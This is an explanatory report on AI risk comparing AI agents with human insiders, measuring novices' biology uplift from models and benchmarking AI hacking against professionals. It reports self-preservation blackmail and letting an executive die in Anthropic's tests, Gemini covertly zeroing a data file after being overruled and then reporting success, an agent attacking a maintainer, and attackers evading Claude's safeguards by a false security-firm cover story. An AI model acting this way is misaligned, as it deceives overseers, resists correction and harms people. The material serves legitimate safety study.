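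That second figure is easy to misread. Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees, one of whom will commit sabotage this year, and 5% of the staff show some worrying behaviour. Even if the saboteur is among those 500 people, the firm would have to look into 499 harmless ones too. Shaw and Sellers stress that only a very small share of any workforce shows all the factors, and that good management can take a person off the path. Their evidence also comes mainly from insiders who got caught, so it would miss a quiet employee who never drank, argued or left a trace.

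Employers can overlook even obvious warnings. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009, had defended suicide bombing to his colleagues for years, yet every written evaluation he received was positive. Disciplining him would have meant a lot of paperwork, and he was about to transfer to another base anyway.

### Why catastrophe by individuals is rare

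Hundreds of thousands of people can fly an airliner and so could deliberately crash one, but almost none of them want to. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot for the airline Germanwings, waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and flew into a mountain, killing himself and 149 others. He needed only a co-pilot's ordinary skills, and the reinforced door that kept the captain out was there to stop hijackers. Investigators suspect only a handful of other airline pilots of anything similar in recent decades.

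Fewer people are capable of more destructive acts, and many attempts at them fail. In 1998 several insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons plant tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb, and the Russian security service says it stopped them. Aum failed repeatedly despite years of work and plenty of money.

A hypothetical example shows how these factors combine. If 50,000 people were able to carry out some terrible attack, one in 10,000 of them tried in a given decade, and nine in ten attempts failed, there would be five attempts a decade and one success every twenty years on average. If 50 million people had the ability and nothing else changed, there would be 5,000 attempts and 500 successes a decade, so in this example the scarcity of skill prevents most of the harm.

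The real factors aren't independent. Someone with ten years of training usually has a career and a family to lose, and fear of prison restrains some of those who are still tempted. But Ivins's motive seems to have come from the same work that gave him his ability. Large losses are also too rare for a few decades of history to show how often to expect them.

### Does the record reassure about AI?

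Some of this history should reassure people about AI agents that are only as capable as humans. An agent no better than Aum's chemists would face the obstacles that defeated them, and it would still need a factory, materials and someone to do the physical work. Most of its very ambitious attempts would probably fail. An agent equal to a competent fraudster would likewise run into the controls that catch fraudsters.

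The scarcity of dangerous people is much less reassuring when it comes to AI agents. A lone human attacker needs both the ability and the wish to do serious harm. With an AI agent, the developer supplies the ability, so a customer may need only the wish. If a million people use an agent with a rare skill, and one in 100,000 of them wants to do serious harm, ten people now have both. None of them needed a decade of training, during which they might have lost interest or attracted attention. The developer's safeguards may stop some of them, but this protection is new, and the record of human attacks contains no evidence about how well it works.

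The record also doesn't help much with misalignment. Murderous pilots are rare, but an AI agent doesn't share people's upbringing, friendships and consciences, so that rarity is no basis for estimating how often an agent will do something harmful that nobody asked for. Ivins and Snowden are perhaps the closest human parallels, because each apparently did harm for a goal he thought worthwhile. Bunn and Sagan warn managers against worrying only about consciously malicious insiders, and that advice applies at least as well to AI agents.

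### Is an AI agent just another insider?

In June 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, went further than most in comparing AI models with human staff. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) calls the risk from AI models in sensitive government work "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. It starts from the American government's definition of insider threat, which requires authorised access and harm to national security but not malice.

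AI models now have the access. They run on classified military networks, and the US military's platform for generative AI, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users. Models have also taken harmful actions in tests, including leaking information, sabotaging work and trying to copy themselves elsewhere. The memorandum matches each of these to a category that security officials already use for people. Models have also lied about what they had done, which the memorandum lists separately as behaviour that could help an insider escape detection.

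This argument works well for consequences. A leaked list of covert agents does the same damage whether Montes or a language model leaks it. The argument is much weaker on likelihood, since most of the examples come from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour need not carry over to real use. They also suggest that AI may pose a greater risk than human insiders, because existing insider programmes cover only people. If so, an official managing both risks would have good reason to distinguish them.

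Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the differences in their July research agenda, *AI Security Priorities*. They write that AI systems inside an organisation combine "the hard parts of both" insider and outsider threats. A bank's software, for example, confines each of its millions of customers to their own account, whatever they type. The bank's few hundred system administrators need much wider access, so colleagues have to approve their riskier commands. AI agents may need access as wide as the administrators' and be as numerous as the customers, in which case there wouldn't be enough people to check them all.

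The bank doesn't have to give an agent all the access an administrator has. Gekker and colleagues recommend temporary identities with permissions for a single task. An agent could ask for permission a thousand times a day, which a human administrator wouldn't tolerate. Somebody still has to read the requests, though, and the agenda identifies reviewers' attention as the limit. Unlike human insiders, agents also need a person's help to plug in a USB stick, follow someone through a secure door or read a password in a notebook. The agenda discloses that some of its authors have a conflict of interest because they work for companies that sell AI security services, but the bank's difficulty doesn't depend on their judgement.

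### The blackmail experiment

The best-known evidence that AI agents might act against their employers is Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", in which models did harm without being told to. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the central scenario, the model learned from the company's email that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers designed the scenario so that the model could either accept its replacement or threaten to expose the affair.

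Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. VentureBeat reported that models in the study also leaked sensitive defence blueprints. In the most extreme version, a model could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life, and most of the models were willing to let the executive die.

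Anthropic called that last set-up "extremely contrived" and said the whole study had forced models to choose between failure and harm. Real workplaces usually offer other options, such as complaining to somebody. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers.

The 96% is therefore the rate of blackmail in one rare situation. If an agent met a threat of replacement, a compromising secret and no honest way out in one task out of ten million, it would commit blackmail about that often. Nobody knows how often such situations really occur. We also can't compare the rate with a human one, because nobody has put a hundred office workers through the same scenario while they believed it was real. The study shows that these models could plan blackmail and would sometimes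 carry it out, but it can't show that they are more treacherous than people.

Anthropic later found a plausible cause. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the behaviour mainly to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tool use. The researchers think that the model, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples in which the model merely advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with far less data.

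The researchers also warn that training a model on scenarios similar to those in the test can raise its score without improving its behavior much elsewhere.

Newer models still misbehave in some invented workplaces. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory that planned an experiment the model had objected to. The model's manager had overruled it and restricted its right to post messages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, for instance by replacing a data file with zeros and then reporting that the job had succeeded. Only one of the eleven other models interfered secretly, in one of 20 runs, though most sometimes intervened openly without permission.

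A rejected objection followed by sabotage looks a lot like CERT's cases. But a human saboteur usually holds a grievance for weeks or months, and colleagues can notice it. Gemini read about the whole dispute in old messages and acted within a single session. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would bring out bad behaviour, so their figures don't fairly rank models or estimate everyday risk.

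In at least one milder case outside the laboratory, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a free program for drawing graphs, rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

### Vetting software

An employer who takes the insider comparison seriously will want to vet an agent before giving it access. *I'm Sorry Dave* finds that none of the usual checks on people transfers directly to agents, although some have loose equivalents. Other checks are much easier to carry out on software.

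| Safeguard | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | Criminal record, education, past jobs | No personal history; published test results and past incidents are the nearest substitute |
| Finances | Debts may make someone easy to bribe | No equivalent |
| Associates | Contact with criminals or foreign agents | No equivalent; the sources of its training data may offer clues |
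| Colleagues' knowledge | People notice drinking, anger or odd hours | No private life to notice; reviewers see only its work |
| Tests of character | Slow, and hard to repeat on someone who remembers the last one | Thousands of runs with small variations |
| Records of conduct | Emails, door logs and other fragments | Potentially every command, along with much of its written reasoning |

Being able to test an agent repeatedly is a large advantage. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his lie detector tests, and the agency had few other ways to test him. With an agent, testers can rerun a scenario and change one detail at a time, such as removing the threat of replacement to see whether the blackmail stops. The results are open to doubt if the model recognises the test or its developer has trained it on something similar.

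Full records help only if someone reads them, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour. Still, the records can expose a plan that a human insider would keep private. Before it swapped the file, Gemini wrote that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, so it should "intervene subtly".

Vetting also has to continue after the agent starts work. People who turn against an employer usually do so after joining, and an agent can also change when its developer updates the model or somebody alters its instructions. *I'm Sorry Dave* warns that a new version may not get the scrutiny the first one did. Replacing the model behind an agent is like hiring someone new, but the new model may keep the access granted to the old one.

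## Does an AI model's expert knowledge make a novice as dangerous as an expert?

An AI model can make up for a malicious customer's lack of skill only if its expertise passes to that person. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in biology, where AI models have outscored specialists on written tests since early 2025. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists that year on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, scored 57% on the same test, compared with 22% for experts, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for the model. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer-based biology tasks, and every agent outperformed the median human expert on all three.

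These models already count as dangerous under a human-equivalence threshold that measures only knowledge. But a novice who wants to make a biological weapon also has to work with living material in a laboratory, where an excellent written answer may not help much.

### How an uplift study works

Researchers measure uplift with randomized controlled trials, like those used to test drugs. They recruit people who lack the skill in question and randomly assign them to use either the internet and an AI model or, in the control group, the internet alone. The control group shows how many novices succeed without AI. If 30% of the people with AI complete a task and 28% of the control group do too, the estimated uplift is only two percentage points.

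Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills, or ask for a written plan that nobody will carry out. They decide in advance which result will count as success (the endpoint), so they can't pick whichever measure looks best afterwards. Ideally, the people who grade the work don't know which volunteers had access to the AI.

A null result means that chance could explain the difference between the groups. The model may not help, or the trial may be too small to detect the help it gives. A null result is good evidence against a large effect only if the trial had high power, meaning a high chance of detecting an effect of that size. Even a large trial tests only particular models, used by particular people for a limited time.

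A trial's result also depends on what the control group uses. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. In a small trial, novices used one or the other to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives lower scores for the Beam group. This suggests that releasing Beam would add little to what people can already get, but both models could still be far more helpful than a search engine. If every developer compared its model only with the latest rival, the danger could rise steadily while each trial showed no uplift.

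The first controlled studies, from 2024, are now mostly of historical interest because they tested much weaker models than today's. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), summarises two of them. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of its 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement in their answers about creating biological threats. The improvement could have been due to chance. The research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI.

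### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The research nonprofit Active Site studied this question in a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial, the largest public one of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They gave everyone four hours of training in how to use AI, then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

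The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus chosen for its safety. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a stock that included irrelevant ones. The researchers measured whether each participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

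In the AI group, 5.2% reached the endpoint, compared with 6.6% of the control group. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about three times in four.

These percentages come from only four successes in the AI group and five in the control group. Two more successes with AI would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

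The researchers planned the trial expecting about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is decent evidence against an enormous effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

The separate tasks give a fuller picture. Active Site reports these success rates:

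| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

If success at each core task were independent of success at the others, we would expect about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the control group to finish all three. The actual rates were higher, partly because participants had to pass the cell task before attempting the virus task, and probably also because a few able people did well at everything. A single average for "novices" doesn't show these people, who would matter most in a real threat.

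The AI group was ahead on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the control group, a significant difference. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. When the work was divided into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so a benefit is likely but not certain.

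In a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees without laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a useful protein. Some had a reasoning model and the others had only the internet. The results somewhat favored those with the model, but ten people are too few to show whether it helped.

The Active Site result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

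The forecasters' views of the wider danger didn't change much. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the result.

### Novices gain much more on paper

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect in work done entirely on a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several AI models raised accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, a figure that compares odds.

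The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. On one virology test, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, so the comparison doesn't show that a novice with a model would beat an expert with the same model. Most of the novices also took part in only one task, and just ten people answered the short questions.

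AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks, which covered virology. The people with AI scored 53% and the control group 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the main scientific paper on the method. If so, part of AI's benefit on the other tasks may have come from helping people find the right information, which matters less to someone who already has it.

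The UK AI Security Institute found a similar advantage in writing laboratory protocols. Novices with AI had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible protocol than novices without it. Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. For example, if one in five novices succeeded without AI, slightly more than half would succeed with it, which is 2.7 times the success rate.

In a small trial Anthropic ran in 2025, novices drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those using only the internet. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But a multiple makes a poor threshold, because it depends on how well the control group does. If the control group scores 25%, even a perfect plan scores only four times as high, so no model could reach a threshold of five. If the control group scores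 2%, a model could reach that threshold with plans that score only 10% and would almost certainly fail.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to set a better threshold in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study for Amazon covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They recruited 527 people, most with a little relevant education, to write plans on behalf of a fictional attacker. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a new plan with AI and when they used AI to improve an old one.

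The specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better for 19% of the biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones. Yet plans in neither field improved enough to meet the study's standard for material uplift. That standard is strict, so smaller improvements may not have been counted. The study found material uplift only in plans for radiological weapons, and Amazon reports that it disappeared in a retest after the company added safeguards.

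### Why the gains shrink in the laboratory

People often attribute the gap between written and physical results to tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to learn from text. For example, a cook can follow a recipe exactly and still not recognise when the dough is ready. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, object that the term lumps together very different skills. Drawing on their team's years of laboratory work, they estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, but that diagnosing a failure nobody has written about takes years of practice. They argue that some of the hardest skills may not be necessary to cause harm.

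The Active Site trial partly supports them. Growing cells takes dexterity and practised observation, and researchers had expected people to find it hard to learn without a teacher. More than half of the control group learned it from the internet. But fewer than one in five people in either group assembled the DNA or produced the virus, so learning the basic skills quickly didn't get most participants through the whole process.

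Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. Participants could do the planning part of that task entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the main obstacle seemed to be the laboratory work.

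Judging by the notebooks, however, many people in the AI group failed because they lacked a workable plan. Of the 77 people in the group, 60 got as far as requesting materials, but only 33 used the right ones in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. Of those 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had had such a plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have succeeded, or roughly a third of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group. That estimate is generous, because the people who planned well may also have been better at the practical work. Practical skill also mattered, since 17 people failed even with a workable plan.

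The null result is less reassuring about newer models because they can give fewer wrong instructions, even if they can't improve a beginner's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better.

Novices may also use a model ineffectively. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Using the models more didn't predict success at growing cells, so heavier use alone probably wouldn't solve the problem. In the study by Zhang and colleagues,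 models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. An agent that does the computer work itself would avoid some of this loss, because it wouldn't depend on a novice to ask the right question.

Active Site's trial could make an attack look either easier or harder than it is. The participants had a laboratory and everything they needed, whereas an attacker would have to get these without attracting attention. The tasks were also separate exercises, and some were simpler than the real work. But the participants had only 156 hours and couldn't ask anyone for help online. A determined attacker could spend years on the project, recruit friends and hire people who don't know what it is for.

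### What newer tests can tell us

Trials like Active Site's can't keep up with new models. Four leading models came out while that trial was running. One of the trial's co-authors writes in a post for METR that it cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year to set up. The co-author recommends running such trials about twice a year and using them to check whether faster tests predict what people can do.

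Most of the evidence on models from late 2026 still comes from the faster tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's model as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no sudden jump. Some tests are getting closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because older tests often use clean images chosen for scientific papers and leave out the confusing results that are common in everyday laboratory work. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out by itself.

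These tests measure the model alone, so they can't show what a novice would do with its help. After learning the 2025 result, Parry's forecasters expected about 7% of a group using AI to finish the core tasks if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had greatly overestimated novices the first time and may now have overcorrected. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for models more capable than Beam, and the results may show whether the new forecasts are too low.

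### Should we worry more about experts?

Some critics think these trials study the wrong people. Aum Shinrikyo's weapon-makers and Bruce Ivins, for example, had scientific training. An expert knows what to ask, notices a wrong answer and already has the practical skills, so a better model should help experts before it helps novices. By the time a complete beginner can finish a difficult project with AI, people with some training may have been benefiting for years. A developer that waits for novices to succeed before adding safeguards could therefore add them too late.

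There is growing evidence that AI helps trained people. Anthropic reports that its protein specialists used Claude Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists wrote plans for a difficult virology task. People using that model averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 (*Section 2*), but nobody produced a complete plan. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic found among Claude's users. The people involved were scientists, although that doesn't show they intended harm.

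Novices as a group can pose as much danger as experts, even if each novice is much less likely to succeed, because there are far more of them. Suppose a country has 100 million people without biological training and 100,000 trained biologists, and one person in a million in each group wants to cause a deadly outbreak. On average, there would be 100 would-be attackers among the untrained and 0.1 among the biologists. If a novice has a one in 10,000 chance of success and a biologist has a one in ten chance, both groups pose the same danger, with 0.01 expected successes each.

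In this example, doubling either group's chance of success adds the same amount of danger. But the biologists' chance is already one in ten, so it can rise at most tenfold, while the novices' chance could rise a thousandfold and still be one in ten. Large numbers of novices could therefore become the greater danger in the long run, even if experts benefit first. The figures are invented, and they don't account for any effect of training on motive.

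Both arguments are good reasons to run trials, but trials of experts are harder to set up. Novices are fairly alike for this purpose, while experts range from recent graduates to professors with twenty years of experience. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare that person's two results. METR's post adds that expert teams are hard to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new. It calls for pilot studies to begin now.

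### When a model beats the experts

When a model outscores experts on a written test, that is good evidence that it has knowledge an attacker might want. If novices can get that knowledge from the model, developers and governments can no longer count on the knowledge being rare. But the score doesn't show that a novice with the model is as dangerous as an expert. In the Active Site trial, people with access to models that had outscored virologists mostly failed at work that a trained biologist would find routine.

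The score can also understate the danger. A model less skilled than a leading virologist but able to identify why an experiment failed might have helped Aum Shinrikyo's inexperienced scientists more than it would help a thousand beginners.

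## How do AI agents compare with skilled human hackers?

Comparing AI agents with people should work at least as well for hacking as for any other skill. Hacking needs no laboratory skills, so researchers can give an agent and a professional the same task and compare the results directly. It also suits the way developers train models, which CSIS notes favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. A break-in is easy to check because the intruder either gets the protected file or doesn't.

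### On a live university network

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the flaws before criminals find them. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these professionals and several AI agents on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines, and staff and students were using them during the test. Each professional received $2,000 and an ordinary student's account, and worked for about ten hours.

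The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. One part manages the job and hands tasks to helper agents, several of which can work at once. Another part checks each finding before submitting it. ARTEMIS runs on existing language models. One version used only OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Every valid flaw earned points for technical difficulty and the damage it could allow.

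| Tester | Flaws reported | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring person | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest person | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring person | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (an earlier research agent), GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. GPT-5 beat five of them when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two inside Codex and none inside CyAgent. Two other agents refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same models and never refused. Whether GPT-5 matched a professional in 2025 therefore depended on the software it ran in. It also depended on which professional it was compared with, since the best of the ten scored more than four times as high as the worst.

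Because the scoring rewarded difficult finds, one person who found 13 valid flaws, with a higher total for potential damage than anyone else, finished behind ARTEMIS. Most of those flaws were technically simple, which wouldn't matter to a criminal. The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a human tester, while the GPT-5 version cost $18.

ARTEMIS and the professionals missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical control page. ARTEMIS worked by typing commands and struggled with the page, so it reported some minor faults there and moved on. It also claimed to have logged in to systems that had sent it back to the login screen, a mistake no person looking at the screen would make. But both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that none of the professionals did. The professionals gave up because modern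 browsers would not open the server's page, but ARTEMIS didn't need a browser.

Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each of them at least once, which suggests that it had trouble recognising where to look but could do the remaining steps. A criminal who is good at spotting likely weaknesses might get much more out of such an agent than it achieves alone.

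The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so the study can't show how an agent would do against people trying to stop it. The test was also shorter than professional ones, which usually last a week or two. Ten people are too few for a reliable ranking, and the models are now more than a year old.

### On simulated company networks

Newer results come mostly from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. The Last Ones, a range from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), imitates a small company, and an agent must complete 32 steps in sequence to take it over. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5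 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

AISI explains that neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and that an agent lost nothing by setting off an alert. The agents also started with a foothold inside the network. These conditions made the ranges easier to attack.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls, and the designers didn't plant a route for the agent to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in the title broke in on all 23 of their completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. The successful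 models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before.

The newer model was also faster and cheaper. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $60 an hour, $168 would pay a human tester for less than three hours.

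AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so these results measure capability, and an ordinary customer would get less help. Unlike the university study, they don't compare agents directly with people, which would require professionals to attack the same range under the same conditions.

Active defence can greatly reduce what AI agents achieve. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) first tested agents on undefended networks, where their success rates ranged from 41% to 100%. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended two of the more realistic networks, the attackers captured none of the 15 machines in a military scenario. In a company scenario, they took three times as long and captured 45% fewer machines. The attacking models were weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the same defence might not hold now, but scores on undefended networks clearly overstate what an agent could do to a company that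 is monitoring its network.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

A range gives a pass or a fail, which makes it hard to see how quickly agents are improving. Researchers therefore also measure an agent's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete at a set success rate. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, even if the agent takes much less or more. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

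To find the horizon, testers time experts on a set of tasks, run the agent on the same tasks and fit a curve to its results. The curve METR uses for software tasks can be written as:

> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here, t is the time an expert needs, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. A time horizon means very little without its success rate, which headlines often leave out.

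In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon for hacking had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. The revision raises the implied growth from nearly threefold a year to nearly sixfold. A separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, produced a similar estimate of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

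Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above AISI's trend, and the institute couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The 4.7-month figure therefore describes progress up to early 2026 fairly well but probably understates the pace since then.

The tests are becoming too easy to measure what AI agents can do. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could read and write on each task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

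A time horizon compares an agent with a person only loosely, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon isn't necessarily as good as an expert who has 12 hours. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Tasks can also take people a long time for different reasons. One may need an insight that comes after hours of failure, while another needs a whole day of dull reading that an agent can finish in minutes.

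### Did harm wait for parity?

In July 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The Japan Times (2025) reports at least 17 victims within about a month, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The agent searched for vulnerable organisations, broke into their networks, took the data and wrote a ransom note for each victim. The criminal directed the work and gave the agent a cover story.

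The extortionist did serious harm in a year when most tests put agents well below skilled professionals. The UK government reported that models succeeded at only about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025. In the university study, Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower than every professional when it ran inside CyAgent. But the same model did much of the detailed work in the version of ARTEMIS that came second, so a careful builder could already get professional-level results from it.

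How much the agent added is harder to establish. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal "with limited technical skills", while The Hacker News (2025) calls the operation sophisticated. Both may be right, since the agent could have supplied the sophistication. But the criminal also wrote standing instructions that Claude Code read at every session, which suggests some competence, and there is no comparison to show what the same person would have managed without AI. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* supports the more worrying reading, that the agent made up for the criminal's lack of skill. It says that some non-technical people may still find Claude Code daunting to install, but that chatbots can help them with that too.

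The second campaign of 2025 involved attackers who already had skill and money. In November Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself.

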